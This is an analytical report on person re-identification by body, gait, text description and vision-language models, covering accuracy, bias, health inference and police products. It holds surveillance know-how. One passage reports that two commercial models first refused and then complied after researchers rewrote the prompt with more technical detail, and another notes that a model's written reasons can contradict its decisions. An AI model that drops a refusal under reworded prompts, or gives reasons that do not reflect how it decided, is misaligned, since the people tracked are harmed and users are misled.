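Other results from the evaluation show how much easier the problem is with a usable face. On concourse footage with a gallery of 48,000 people, the best algorithm missed 5% of the people it should have found, down from 35% in 2015. It produced ten false positives in 48 hours of video. The 5% is approximate because the footage included only 50 actors, but no published body or gait result is close to it.

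### Distance, angle and weather

Hom and colleagues found that face recognition with cooperative subjects and long lenses was possible at 300 metres, even in strong turbulence. Accuracy fell significantly at 650 metres and beyond.

Aykac and colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory tested five whole-body systems on BRIAR-type footage from up to 500 metres. On clips from beyond 250 metres, body matching alone was more accurate than face matching alone for most systems, and combining the cues improved accuracy further. Steep views from masts and roofs were harder than close views at eye level, as were drone views, but the drone test included only 44 people, compared with more than 200 in the others.

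A second Oak Ridge analysis, *From Data to Insights* (2024), tested which conditions best predict a system's match scores. Its linear model, which adds up a separate contribution from each condition, included temperature, wind, sunlight, turbulence and the camera's position. Image resolution and distance were the best predictors of accuracy. A linear model can miss combinations, such as turbulence that matters only at long range, so this result doesn't rule out an effect of weather. Xiaoming Liu, who leads the FarSight project, told *The Economist* that performance drops considerably in warm weather, at very steep angles and beyond a kilometre, according to Biometric Update.

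### Fusion methods in 2026

Newer methods choose the cues more selectively. *FusionAgent* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a small vision-language model to select which recognition networks to run, based on what each clip shows. If a clip shows only a person's back, for example, the model can leave out the face network, whose scores would be mostly noise.

Yao, Nazarovs and colleagues (2026), in *Identity-Conditioned Score Fusion for Open-Set Person Re-Identification*, adjust the weights for each person in the gallery. A man with an unusual walk may be easiest to recognise by gait, and a very tall woman by build. For each person and each network, they calculate

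d′ = (average score with own pictures − average score with other people's) / typical spread of the scores

Suppose the gait network gives a man's own videos an average score of 0.7 and other people's 0.4, with a spread of 0.1. Its d′ is 3. If the body network gives 0.8 and 0.7 with the same spread, its d′ is only 1, even though it scores correct matches higher. With only these two networks, the method gives gait about 74% of the weight. It is designed not to rely on gait alone, because a few gallery videos are weak evidence of which network works best for him.

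The method also corrects for people who get high match scores when compared with strangers, perhaps because they have an average build. Without this correction, they would cause a disproportionate share of false alarms. On CCVID, a set of videos in which people change clothes, the correction reduced the false non-identification rate (FNIR) from 19.1% to 11.0% for one combination of networks.

The table shows FNIR at 1% FPIR for three clothes-changing datasets.

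| Dataset | People in the test | Face network alone | Best single network | Best fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCVID | 151 | 13.0% | 13.0% | 9.2% |
| MEVID | 54 | 98.8% | 49.7% | 48.2% |
| LTCC | 75 | 99.8% | 42.0% | 29.1% |

Faces account for most of the success on CCVID. Gait alone reaches 76.7% rank-1 accuracy there but has an FNIR of 71.1%, the same gap as in BRIAR. On MEVID, where the face network is almost useless, the best fusion barely improves on a single body network.

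The improvement on LTCC is larger but uncertain. Each trial treats a fifth of the people as absent from the gallery, which leaves only about 100 searches for measuring false alarms. A single search can therefore determine where the 1% threshold falls, and the result varied by about 21 points between trials. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that these datasets contain too few such searches to test very low false alarm rates.

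*Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* takes another approach to the open-set problem for faces, using agreement among the top matches instead of a score threshold to predict whether someone is in the gallery. Test footage is also improving. *GaitFace* (2026), a dataset modelled on border crossings, pairs mobile phone pictures of people's faces with long-distance outdoor recordings of their faces and gaits.

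## Searching video with words and general-purpose AI models

Instead of supplying a picture, an operator can type a description of a person, such as a witness's account of a woman in a red coat with a grey backpack. A text-based person search then ranks the pictures in the gallery by how well they fit the description. Vision-language models (VLMs) can help with both these searches and ordinary re-ID, with little or no training on pedestrians.

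### Searching from a description

A text-based system has one network for images and another for text. Engineers train them together on pictures of people paired with descriptions. Training moves each picture's embedding towards that of its own description and away from those of others, so the two networks share one embedding space. The embedding of "woman, red coat, grey backpack" then lies close to the embeddings of pictures of women who fit that description. The rest of the search works as before, with the text's embedding as the query. An archive of embeddings from an ordinary re-ID network would not be enough, because the image and text networks must be trained together.

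The usual test is CUHK-PEDES, which has 40,206 images of 13,003 people and about two descriptions per image. According to *LightAIR* (2026), the test portion contains 3,074 images of 1,000 people. *Harnessing Weak Pair Uncertainty for Text-based Person Search* (2026) reports a rank-1 accuracy of 77.9% and a rank-10 accuracy of 94.6%. *ROGLE* (2026) reports a rank-1 accuracy of 76.9% on CUHK-PEDES but 67.0% on ICFG-PEDES, whose test portion has the same number of people and more than six times as many images.

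These scores would probably be lower with descriptions from real witnesses. Annotators write the descriptions in such datasets while looking at the picture, whereas a witness works from memory and may have noticed only the coat. Text also lets an operator search for everyone who fits a description, such as men with walking sticks, rather than for one particular person.

### Follow-up questions

Follow-up questions can add detail to a vague description. Qian, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *What Should We Ask Next?*, trained a small vision-language model called RAVEL to write these questions. RAVEL generates each question from the conversation so far and the four highest-ranked pictures. The system then adds the answer to the description and searches again.

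In training, RAVEL tries several questions at the same point in a search. The reward for each is mainly

1/(new rank) − 1/(old rank)

where the ranks are those of the right person before and after the answer. There is a bonus for reaching first place. In one example the right person starts at rank 31. A question about the jacket moves her down to rank 38, for a reward of about −0.006, and a question about her shoes moves her up to rank 2, for a reward of about 0.47.

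The table shows rank-1 accuracy over 7,373 searches. LLaVA-ReID is an earlier question-asking model built for this task, and GPT-5.6 Luna is a general-purpose OpenAI model with no training for it.

| Questioner | First description | After 3 questions | After 5 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL | 37.6% | 64.1% | 73.7% |
| LLaVA-ReID | 37.6% | 60.1% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 37.6% | 46.4% | 47.9% |

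It is hard to predict which questions will help. A larger VLM's usefulness ratings for 2,000 questions had almost no correlation with the improvement in rank (about 0.05), and human ratings of 101 questions did no better. Open questions about one feature, such as the hair, helped about three times as much as yes-or-no questions.

The "witness" in these tests is a language model that answers from a full description of the person. A human witness may forget details and guess when pressed about the colour of someone's shoes, and a wrong guess then stays in the search text.

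*Interactive Person Retrieval with On-the-Fly Visual Feedback* (Qian, Zhang and Wang, 2026), a second paper by the same team, has the witness look at a picture of a candidate and say how the wanted person differs. This should correct a search quickly, but looking at pictures of strangers might also alter a real witness's memory, a problem that tests with a simulated witness can't reveal.

*Human-centered Interactive Learning via MLLMs for Text-to-Image Person Re-identification* (2025) refines the query without further help from the witness. A VLM picks a candidate that seems to fit the text and answers questions about that picture, and the system adds the answers to the query. If the candidate is the wrong person, the added details describe someone else and make the search less accurate.

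### Vision-language models as teachers and direct matchers

A VLM can write descriptions for training another network. DIFFER, for example, uses such captions to separate identity from clothing. The method in *Chat-Driven Text Generation and Interaction for Person Retrieval* (2025) prompts a VLM to describe each person, then to answer questions about details, such as whether the person is riding a bicycle, and merges the answers into a longer text. Generating descriptions this way saves the cost of human annotators, but the trained network may also learn the VLM's mistakes.

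A VLM can also compare pictures directly. In *MMReID-Bench*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models a query and four gallery pictures, one of them correct, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. GPT-4.1 was right 92.3% of the time on ordinary pictures (from DukeMTMC, the dataset its creators withdrew in 2019), 78.6% after a change of clothes and 63.1% when matching between infrared and colour. Several other models were no better than chance on ordinary pictures.

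Choosing among four people is much easier than searching a gallery. If each stranger had the same independent chance of looking more like the query than the right person does, accuracy of 92.3% against three strangers would fall to about 7% against a hundred. The real drop would be smaller because errors tend to cluster on a few difficult queries.

Hambarde, Samale and Proença set a harder test in *Human Re-ID Meets LVLMs* (January 2025). They took 20 queries from Market-1501, half of which a specialist network had got wrong, and paired each with the 20 gallery pictures the network ranked most similar. Four commercial models judged whether each pair showed the same person, and were right 41% to 54% of the time. The published precision and recall imply that fewer than 40% of the pairs matched, so always answering "different" would have been more accurate than all four models. ChatGPT-4o recognised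 99% of the true matches, but mainly because it answered "same" so often, and fewer than half of those answers were correct.

The models also gave many pictures identical similarity scores, which made it impossible to rank the pictures properly. Newer models would probably do better on both tests, but neither test covers the leading models of late 2026.

### Judging a shortlist

Using a VLM to compare a query with every picture in a large gallery would be very slow, so most systems let a re-ID network find a shortlist and use the VLM only to reorder it. Li and Gong (2026), in *Multimodal LLM-Empowered Re-Ranking for Generalizable Person Re-Identification*, fine-tune a VLM to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether two pictures show the same person. They use the probability the model assigns to "No" as a distance, so a pair with a 30% probability of "No" has a distance of 0.3. They then combine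 this with the distance from the re-ID network. Using the probability instead of the answer itself avoids most of the ties that Hambarde and colleagues encountered.

Dominguez-Dager and colleagues did no fine-tuning in their November 2026 study. They used Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight VLM with 27 billion parameters, to reorder candidates from two specialist networks, SapiensID and DIFFER. They tested this method on CHIRLA, the seven-month office dataset with 22 people.

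Each specialist ranks the gallery separately. If both put the same person first, the system returns SapiensID's ranking unchanged. Otherwise, it merges the top eight pictures from each and removes duplicates. The VLM receives the query and these candidates, each with a label printed above it, and lists the candidates from most to least likely.

The table gives rank-1 accuracy. "Averaged scores" is the best of three simple ways of combining the specialists without a VLM.

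| CHIRLA test | SapiensID | Averaged scores | VLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different days | 35.5% | 41.0% | 46.9% |
| Different days, several cameras | 43.4% | 48.6% | 57.0% |
| Same session, several cameras | 61.3% | 64.5% | 76.1% |
| Same session, person reappears | 65.5% | 65.9% | 77.4% |
| Average | 51.4% | 55.0% | 64.4% |

The average gain over SapiensID is 12.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 9.3 to 16.8. The interval accounts for the small number of people, but not for how results might differ in another office or on a street.

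The specialists disagreed on about 60% of queries. In these cases the merged shortlist contained the right person 91% of the time, so the judge had plenty of room to improve the ranking. When the specialists agreed, they were right 75% of the time, and skipping the judge saved about a third of the computation. Calling the judge for every query would have raised rank-1 accuracy by only 0.7 points, which is not statistically significant, and mAP by 3.3 points.

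Even so, the system needed roughly 380 times as much computation as averaging the specialists' scores. The rule for when to call the judge also relies on a gallery labelled by person, so that the system can tell whether two pictures show the same individual. Footage from a railway station has no such labels, so an operator would need another way to detect disagreement or would have to call the judge every time.

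The search was closed-set. The researchers left out 2,427 of CHIRLA's 12,815 queries because the person was not in the gallery or counted only as a distractor. The study therefore doesn't show whether the judge can detect when the right person is absent. The queries in the test across different days came from only ten people.

The pictures are also sharp enough to show faces, so the test did not measure matching by body alone. The prompt includes instructions for the VLM to concentrate on build, skin tone, gender and age and not to rely mainly on clothing, but removing the clothing instruction made no significant difference to accuracy. Clearly identifying the query picture for the model did help, adding as much as 8.5 points on one test.

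With shortlists of six, swapping the order of DIFFER's and SapiensID's candidates changed the judge's top choice in 18% to 31% of the cases that reached it. In one error, the VLM moved the correct pictures from ranks 2–4 down to ranks 9–11, apparently because it treated long hair as a sign that a person was female.

### Whether the written reasons are the real ones

ReID-R, the 2026 model from Zhang and colleagues, generates an explanation before deciding whether two people match. The explanation might be that both carry the same prominent bag. Such explanations would help an investigator if they showed what the decision depended on.

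ReID-R starts from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general VLM, and trains it in two stages. The model first learns to describe people in ways that distinguish a matching picture from a non-matching one. It then learns to compare pairs of pictures, with a reward for each correct answer and a further reward when a correct answer comes with descriptions that fit the pictures. The reward does not measure whether the answer depends on the descriptions.

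The training made little difference on Market-1501, where the same system had a rank-1 accuracy of 96.3% with the original VLM and 96.5% with ReID-R. It helped more on CUHK03, a harder dataset, where accuracy rose from 85.6% to 87.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger commercial model, reached 77.6% there.

Zhang and colleagues support the quality of the explanations with selected examples. In one, a version of ReID-R trained without the first stage wrote that a candidate's posture was both impossible to make out and consistent with the query, yet this version still reached 95.9% on Market-1501. A model can evidently match people well while giving contradictory reasons, so sensible reasons are weak evidence of how it decides.

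The judge study, which used a different model, supports the same conclusion. Removing the instruction to reason step by step lowered rank-1 accuracy only from 73.7% to 73.6% on the one test where the researchers tried it.

Editing the pictures would directly test whether ReID-R's explanations are accurate. If the explanation for a match is a bag, erasing the bag should make the match less likely, and erasing something not in the explanation should have little effect. Until someone runs such a test, investigators should treat the explanation as a list of details to check in the original video. A fluent explanation may make a doubtful match look more certain than a score alone would.

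### Developers' rules and refusals

Companies that run models on their own servers can set rules for how the models are used. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit facial recognition databases without the subjects' consent and "real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces". Police and intelligence agencies need the company's approval. OpenAI's *Complying with the EU AI Act's prohibited practices requirements* also lists as prohibited scraping faces from CCTV footage and real-time biometric identification for law enforcement.

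None of these rules mentions clothing or build. A shopkeeper might upload last week's video and ask which clips show the woman in the red coat. The search creates no face database and does not happen in real time. Her build and gait might count as biometric, but her coat is hard to describe that way. OpenAI also has a general ban on monitoring or profiling people's private or sensitive information without authorisation, but the policy doesn't make clear whether this covers the request.

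Anthropic's *Usage Policy* more clearly prohibits tracking people without their consent through their location, biometrics or movements, including by "analysis of previously collected data". It also prohibits using Anthropic's models to build or improve surveillance tools for these purposes. The rule should apply to following a stranger from camera to camera, whether the system recognizes them by their face or their coat, because both methods track their movements. Anthropic may agree on different terms with some government customers.

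The models' actual behavior is less certain. In the January 2025 test, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at first refused to compare the pictures. ChatGPT-4o described the task as facial recognition, applying a rule about faces to low-resolution pictures of whole bodies. Both models complied after Hambarde and colleagues wrote a longer prompt with detailed technical instructions. The researchers did not count how often each model refused. GPT-4.1 answered 92.3% of the ordinary comparisons in *MMReID-Bench* correctly, so it can't have refused more than about 8% of them.

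There seems to be no published refusal rate for leading 2026 models asked to match strangers by body or clothing. The nearest evidence is for a different task, labelling private content in pictures. *PriCBMs* (2026) found high refusal rates among commercial models accessed over the internet, while models run on the researchers' own computers answered for every picture. Measuring refusals for re-identification would not be difficult, because *MultiPriv* (2025), a privacy benchmark, already includes re-identification examples and an automatic check for refusals.

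A developer's rules are also much harder to enforce on a model that people can download. The judge model in the CHIRLA study ran on two graphics cards under the researchers' control, so no company could see or block the requests.

### Skill, cost and access to footage

General models reduce the skill needed to search for people. Dominguez-Dager and colleagues trained nothing, used specialist networks that anyone can download, and found that the exact wording of the task hardly mattered. An operator could later swap in a stronger VLM without collecting new pictures of pedestrians. The four commercial models of January 2025 did worse on hard pairs than always answering "different", and less than two years later an open model could improve on the rankings of two specialist networks. The tests differ too much to measure the progress exactly, but it appears considerable.

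Re-identification still relies heavily on specialist networks. In the CHIRLA study, they found the candidates, and the VLM could choose only from their shortlist. RAVEL, a small model trained for its task, beat GPT-5.6 Luna by 26 points after five questions. The pattern is similar for face recognition. Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026) tested nine open VLMs in *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*. The only one specially trained on faces had an error rate of 5.1% on their main test, compared with 8.5% for the next best. They conclude that no current VLM comes close to a dedicated face recognition system.

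Computing time also limits what a VLM can do alone. Öztürk and colleagues needed about 20 days on a powerful graphics processor to test each model on up to 10,000 comparisons, many involving dozens of pictures. A re-ID network processes each picture once, and comparing the stored embeddings afterwards takes almost no time.

A VLM is practical for a small search, however. In the station example, timing alone narrowed the search to 160 people. A VLM could compare them 16 at a time in ten requests, then compare the best match from each group in one more, without a re-ID network. Searching a million stored pictures this way would take 62,500 requests in the first round alone, and each round would add to the risk of dropping the right person.

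General models therefore make the most difference to people with a few hours of video and no technical staff, such as a landlord, an employer or a stalker with access to a building's cameras. These users would also be the least likely to know how often such a search picks the wrong person. But a model can search only the footage its user has, so most people still can't follow a stranger beyond the few cameras they control. A city's police force can obtain footage from hundreds of cameras, but it could already buy specialist software to search it.

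## Accuracy across groups of people and what body data reveals

A rank-1 score is an average over everyone in the test, so a good score can hide a group whom the system often misses or confuses with one another. Face recognition has large official tests for this problem. In 2019 NIST measured how the accuracy of face recognition algorithms varied with sex, age, and race or country of birth. In many of the algorithms, though not all, false positive rates differed much more between groups than false negative rates did. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* web page adds a second report from 2022 and a table of error rates by age, sex and race, last updated in March 2025.

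No comparable test seems to exist for body or gait recognition. The NIST biometric tests that Grother listed in a 2026 presentation cover faces, irises, fingerprints, tattoos and voices. The nearest official study of whole-body recognition, *From Data to Insights*, focuses on drones, raised cameras and distance. Some researchers have begun to collect the labels a demographic test would need. *GaitFace* records each volunteer's age, sex and skin colour for future work on fairness, but most of them have lighter skin.

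The existing evidence comes from smaller studies designed to measure other things. Some show that systems have difficulty with a dataset from a new place, and others show what an embedding reveals about a body. Very few compare how often a system fails for different groups.

### The Iranian dataset

*IUST_PersonReId* (Sedighi Moghaddam, Anvari and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset built to include the modest dress common in Iran, particularly the hijab. It contains 117,455 images of 1,847 people. The footage comes from a university campus, a fruit shop, a hypermarket and a mosque, and from the Arbaeen procession in Iraq, one of the world's largest Muslim gatherings.

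The researchers trained two networks, SOLIDER and CLIP-ReID, on part of this dataset and tested them on other people from it. They compared the results with the same networks' scores on older datasets. The table shows mAP.

| Training and test data | SOLIDER | CLIP-ReID |
|---|---|---|
| Market-1501 | 93.1% | 89.7% |
| MSMT17 | 65.4% | 73.3% |
| DukeMTMC | 52.9% | 82.8% |
| Iranian dataset | 42.4% | 51.6% |

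SOLIDER scored about 51 points lower on the Iranian dataset than on Market-1501, and CLIP-ReID about 38 points lower. Sedighi Moghaddam and colleagues attribute much of the drop to dress. But Market-1501 is unusually easy, and the gap between the Iranian dataset and MSMT17 is only 22 to 23 points. SOLIDER also scored 30 points below CLIP-ReID on DukeMTMC, where both networks processed images of the same people, so the choice of network and training settings can matter as much as the people in the pictures.

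The Iranian footage differs from Market-1501 in many ways besides dress. It comes from 19 cameras of varying quality, some at odd angles, and people walk from bright streets into dark interiors. The team filmed the procession with handheld cameras. Some of the footage shows religious mourning, when most people wear black, so part of the difficulty comes from the occasion rather than everyday clothing.

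Many bodies are also partly hidden. The researchers sorted pictures by how many of 18 points on the body were visible. CLIP-ReID's mAP was 58.8% on clear pictures and 27.8% on pictures with fewer than half the points visible. Occlusion lowers accuracy a lot, but it can't be the only cause of the low scores, because the score on clear pictures is still 31 points below the score on Market-1501.

The Iranian pictures seem to be hard in themselves, either because the footage is poor or because so many people in it look alike. Results across datasets suggest that unfamiliar dress is not the main problem. CLIP-ReID scored only 6.7% on the Iranian dataset after training on Market-1501. When it was trained on the Iranian dataset and tested on Market-1501, it scored 39.6%, almost as high as after training on DukeMTMC (41.7%). If the main problem were a mismatch between two styles of dress, accuracy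 should have been low in both directions.

Researchers would need a different experiment to separate those two explanations. They could film the same volunteers on the same cameras, once in similar dark coverings and once in their other clothes, and compare the errors.

### Error rates for women and men

Sedighi Moghaddam and colleagues also report accuracy separately for women and men, which is better evidence about unequal treatment because everyone comes from the same dataset. The dataset has 1,338 men and 509 women, so the researchers repeated the test with equal numbers after removing some of the men. The table shows rank-1 accuracy.

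| Network and data | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOLIDER, original data | 59.8% | 35.0% | 24.8 points |
| SOLIDER, balanced data | 40.4% | 30.3% | 10.1 points |
| CLIP-ReID, original data | 68.3% | 45.6% | 22.7 points |
| CLIP-ReID, balanced data | 69.6% | 44.7% | 24.9 points |

With 1,428 queries, gaps of more than 20 points are very unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers conclude that balancing the data reduces the bias without removing it, but SOLIDER's gap narrowed only because its accuracy for men fell sharply, and CLIP-ReID's gap grew slightly. Neither network became more accurate for women. Removing men from the data is a poor substitute for adding women, however, so a larger collection of women's pictures might still help.

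The researchers attribute the remaining gap to the hijab and modest clothing, which leave fewer distinctive features. This is plausible, but they did not compare women in different kinds of dress. Women and men may also have passed different cameras or visited different sites, which could explain some of the gap.

These closed-set results don't show how often an open-set search would raise a false alarm about an innocent woman. That is a serious omission, given what NIST found about false positives for faces.

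*What really matters for person re-identification* (2025) measures how much each attribute contributes to overall accuracy, not how accuracy differs between groups. It uses a linear model to predict accuracy from the attributes a system includes. On Market-1501, lower-clothing colour added about 2.0 points, upper-clothing colour 1.4 and age 1.2. Sex had no detectable effect (95% confidence interval −0.8 to 0.5 points).

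That result is compatible with a large gap in accuracy between women and men. The information that the wanted person is a woman may add little if her coat and build already suggest it, and the system could still confuse women with one another twice as often as it confuses men with one another.

### What an embedding records about the body

*AttriBE* examines the embeddings themselves, using 704,999 video frames of 2,077 people from the BRIAR footage. Its authors took three re-ID networks and estimated how much each embedding reveals about four attributes: body mass index (BMI, weight adjusted for height), sex, pitch (the up-or-down angle of the view) and yaw (which way the person faces). The measure is mutual information, which for attributes with separate categories is

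I(X; Z) = Σ p(x, z) log [ p(x, z) / (p(x) p(z)) ]

Here X is the embedding and Z is the attribute. If the two are unrelated, the probability of seeing them together equals the product of their separate probabilities, so every logarithm is zero and the mutual information is too. If half the people are women, an embedding that always reveals a person's sex has a mutual information of 0.69, using natural logarithms. The value is 0.37 if the embedding allows a correct guess 90% of the time, and 0 if it allows guesses no better than chance.

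An embedding of 1,536 numbers has too many possible values for anyone to count these probabilities directly. The researchers therefore trained a small network, T, on pairs made up of an embedding and an attribute value. In true pairs, both come from the same picture. In mismatched pairs, the value comes from somewhere else. The network learns to make

average of T over true pairs − log(average of e^T over mismatched pairs)

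as large as possible, and the result is an estimate of a lower bound on the mutual information. If an embedding contained nothing about BMI, true and mismatched pairs would look the same and the best possible value would be zero. The researchers trained T five times for each measurement and averaged the results.

The final layer of all three networks held the most information about BMI, followed by pitch, sex and yaw. Information about yaw peaked in the middle layers and then fell, which makes sense because the same person can face any direction. BMI became more prominent in the later layers, and in a network called PFD its score rose from about 0.6 in the early layers to more than 1.2 in the last.

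This ranking calls for caution because the scores have different limits. With 887 men and 1,190 women, the score for sex could not exceed 0.68 even if every embedding revealed it perfectly. BMI varies continuously and has no such limit, so PFD's BMI score of 1.2 is higher than any possible score for sex. The authors acknowledge that scores depend on how much an attribute varies and that comparisons between attributes are uncertain. An earlier version of the work, *A Quantitative Evaluation of the Expressivity of BMI, Pose and Gender* (Pal, Huang and Chellappa, 2025), interpreted the ranking less cautiously, as a sign of BMI's "dominant role in recognition".

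Even a high score does not show that the system makes more errors for heavy or thin people. Build helps distinguish people, so a network that did not use it would probably recognise everyone less well. *AttriBE* warns against treating the BMI signal as bias. An embedding could also contain no information about sex and still fail more often for women, if their pictures were darker or their clothes more alike.

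Attribute information also had no simple relation to accuracy among the three networks. SemReID had the best rank-1 accuracy, 34.8%, and its embeddings generally revealed the least about attributes. PFD came second at 32.9%, and its embeddings revealed the most.

Encoding BMI could still lead to unequal errors if the network placed people of similar build close together. Suppose a gallery holds 1,000 strangers whose BMI is normally distributed with a mean of 27 and a standard deviation of 5. About 159 of them are within one unit of a person with a BMI of 27, but only about 6 are within one unit of a person with a BMI of 40, so the person of average build has many more potential false matches. But if police search for someone with a BMI of 40, the same six people may account for most of the false matches. Measuring this would require false match rates by BMI, which *AttriBE* does not report.

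### How unequal errors could arise

Clothing, disability and age can cause false matches by making strangers look alike, and missed matches by changing how a person looks or walks between recordings. A false match can lead to an innocent person being followed or stopped. The table shows which effects researchers have measured.

| Circumstance | Probable error | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
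| Uniforms | False matches | Inferred from measured errors on same-colour clothing |
| Religious dress | False matches and low ranks | Lower accuracy measured for women in the Iranian dataset, cause uncertain |
| Loose clothing | Missed matches | Measured for coats in gait tests, but not by group |
| Wheelchairs and walking aids | Both | Inferred |
| Pregnancy | Missed matches over months | Inferred |
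| Children's growth | Missed matches over months or years | Inferred |
| Ageing | Missed matches over years | More variable gait measured in older people, error rates inferred |
| Skewed training data | Both, for people rare in the data | Inferred for most groups |

Existing research suggests most directly that uniforms would cause errors, since the Hamburg study found many more false matches between people wearing the same colour. Nurses on one ward wear the same colour and cut, and often the same shoes. A network trained to ignore clothes would help, but it would have to rely more on faces, hair and build.

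Religious dress can also hinder systems that don't depend on the colour of clothes. *Appearance invariant Entry-Exit matching using visual soft biometric traits* (2019) describes a system that used height, build and skin colour to match people entering and leaving a building. The system had difficulty extracting skin colour when religious dress covered the whole body, and headwear distorted its height estimates. It also had trouble telling apart people of the same race with similar height, build and complexion. The paper gives no error rates for the people affected.

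Loose clothing also makes the walk itself harder to measure. *Can a single ordinary video camera measure how you walk* (2026), a research summary from the Canadian MSK Rehab Research Network, describes a test of 46 healthy adults walking on a treadmill in motion-sensor suits. A network estimated their movements from ordinary video, with typical errors of about 3 centimetres in position and 4 degrees in joint angle. Errors were larger for people in looser clothes and somewhat larger for taller or heavier people. The researchers did not control what each person wore and did not try to recognise anyone. But skeleton-based gait recognition starts from similar estimates, so it might well be less accurate for these groups too.

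The same network smoothed out some natural variation in how people moved. In a recognition system, this could remove a slight limp or uneven arm swing that would have helped distinguish someone. All the participants were young, and none had a walking disorder.

The effects on wheelchair users are a matter of inference. Somebody in a wheelchair has no gait cycle, so a network trained only on walkers has no familiar pattern to compare. It may rely on the outline of the chair and confuse two people who use the same model of chair. But a wheelchair is conspicuous, so its user may be very easy to follow through a station where nobody else has one. The network would probably often fail to recognize a person who uses a wheelchair on some days and crutches on others.

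Pregnancy changes a person's outline and gait within months. Children's proportions change as well as their height, so scaling every silhouette to the same size does not remove the effect of growth. The loss of accuracy would depend on the time between recordings. A useful study would record children or pregnant women every few weeks and compare their rate of missed matches with that of non-pregnant adults over the same period.

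Skewed training data could make all these problems worse, because training does little to teach a network the differences between people who seldom appear in the data. *Gait Recognition in the Wild* (2022), which describes the GREW dataset, reports similar numbers of men and women but acknowledges that race, age and dress are "inevitably biased" by where and when the team filmed. It suggests drawing a balanced training sample from the large dataset, but the Iranian results are a reason to test that remedy before relying on it.

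### Sex, weight, age and health

The features that help a system recognise a person can also reveal traits such as sex and body mass index (BMI). Metz and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict sex from body embeddings, although the networks that produced the embeddings had learned only to recognise people. *AttriBE* found that information about BMI also persisted in infrared footage, which has no visible colour. That part of the study covered only 251 people, whose builds and ages varied little.

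Other researchers deliberately train networks to infer such traits. In *RA-GAR* (2025), Wang, Hou and colleagues collected over 120,000 walking sequences from 533 people and labelled 15 attributes. They note that earlier work concentrated on sex, age and emotions. Two of the five authors also work for Watrix, a gait recognition company.

According to Adrien's *Juste en vous regardant marcher, une IA détecte vos maladies* (2026), the broadest study of health appeared in *Nature Medicine* on 6 November 2026. Adam Gabet and colleagues at the Weizmann Institute of Science in Israel recorded 3,328 adults with a depth camera that tracked 26 joints. Öz writes that the participants walked on a treadmill at 3 kilometres an hour and at their own pace, walked in place, rose from a chair and stood still. The researchers trained a network to fill in hidden parts of the recordings, then used its numerical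 description of each person's movement to predict laboratory results, illnesses and habits.

They found statistically significant associations with 1,887 of 3,210 health characteristics. If movement were unrelated to health, about 160 would pass the usual 5% test by chance, so most of these associations are probably real. Many could still be weak, because in a sample of 3,328 people a correlation of only about 0.034 is statistically significant, and it explains roughly 0.1% of the variation between people.

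The strongest predictions were of build. *Походка выдаёт тайны организма. ИИ нашёл 1887 подсказок о здоровье* (Antipov, 2026) reports correlations between predicted and actual values of 0.91 for BMI, 0.83 for fat around the internal organs and 0.69 for age. If the population's standard deviation is 5 units for BMI and 10 years for age, the typical errors are about 2 units and 7 years.

Adding movement data to a model that already included age, height, BMI and internal fat improved predictions for all 18 body systems in men and 17 of 18 in women. It also improved predictions of diabetes, depression, insomnia and medication use. The team reports that movement was as informative about liver stiffness, a sign of scarring, as liver blood tests.

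These results do not amount to a diagnosis. The participants were generally healthy and mostly Ashkenazi Jewish adults living in Israel, and the model has not been independently tested in another population. The company that makes the depth camera took part in the study. Gabet told Öz that medical use would first require clinical studies showing clear separation between people with and without a condition.

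Even a fairly accurate predictor would be unreliable for judging individuals. Suppose an employer screens 1,000 workers, of whom 50 have a particular illness. If the system detects 80% of those 50 and wrongly flags 20% of the other 950, it flags 40 people who have the illness and 190 who do not.

Street cameras, which usually record no depth, would probably do worse. Build is the trait they are most likely to reveal, since it shows in a single picture. Detecting sleep apnoea or liver disease from their footage is much more speculative.

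According to Antipov, several short clips totalling 10 or 30 seconds worked about as well as one continuous recording of the same length. A single camera may film only three seconds of somebody's walk, but re-ID can link clips from ten cameras to give 30 seconds. Clips linked over several months could also show that the person has gained weight or begun to limp.

An operator who stores body embeddings may therefore be able to infer such traits later, even without the original video. The operator would need trait labels for some of the people in the archive, and could then train a small network to predict the same traits for everyone else.

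## Use by police, security agencies and businesses

Most public information about products that track people without using their faces comes from the companies that sell them. A contract is weak evidence that the buyer uses the software, since a police force can buy a product and never switch it on. Use is also weak evidence that the software works, since a search may contribute nothing to a case.

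### Veritone Track

The best-documented American product is Track, from the software company Veritone. Its technology comes from Vision Semantics, a spin-off from Queen Mary University of London founded in 2007 by Sean Gong, a professor of visual computation. Veritone bought the technology in August 2022 and launched the product later that year as Veritone Tracker.

The software finds people in a collection of recorded videos and stores each one as what Veritone calls a "human-like object". An investigator picks out a person of interest in one video, and the software looks for similar figures in the others. The investigator checks the possible matches, and the correct ones form a timeline of the person's movements.

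MIT Technology Review's *How a new type of AI is helping police skirt facial recognition* (2025) gives the fullest independent account of Track. The tool can analyse footage from police body cameras, drones, YouTube, doorbell cameras and phones. Users can search by body size, gender, hair colour and style, shoes, clothing and accessories. They can't search by skin tone, but the algorithm uses it to tell people apart. The Marshall Project's *How AI-Powered Police Forces Watch Your Every Move* omits this use and reports only that the algorithm can't track people by skin colour.

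### The claim that Track uses no biometrics

In *A better way to track persons and vehicles of interest*, Veritone advertises tracking "without using biometric data" or personally identifiable information. Queen Mary University of London describes re-ID as working without facial features "or any other physical characteristics". That can't be true of Veritone's Track, which uses body size and hair.

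It is less clear whether body size is biometric. Biometric Update's *US police tracking people using AI that identifies non-biometric attributes* treats it as a grey area, because a person's shape can change while irises and fingerprints generally don't. Whether the law counts body size as biometric depends on the jurisdiction.

Track may also be using faces unintentionally, as some networks trained on whole bodies do.

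The claim about personal information is more accurate for a search's inputs than for its results. In StateScoop's *New vehicle and people tracking software doesn’t need biometrics or license plates*, Jon Gacek, who runs Veritone's public-sector business, said that investigators searching for riot suspects "generally know who they are" and only need to find them in the footage. In such a case, the timeline is about a named person from the start.

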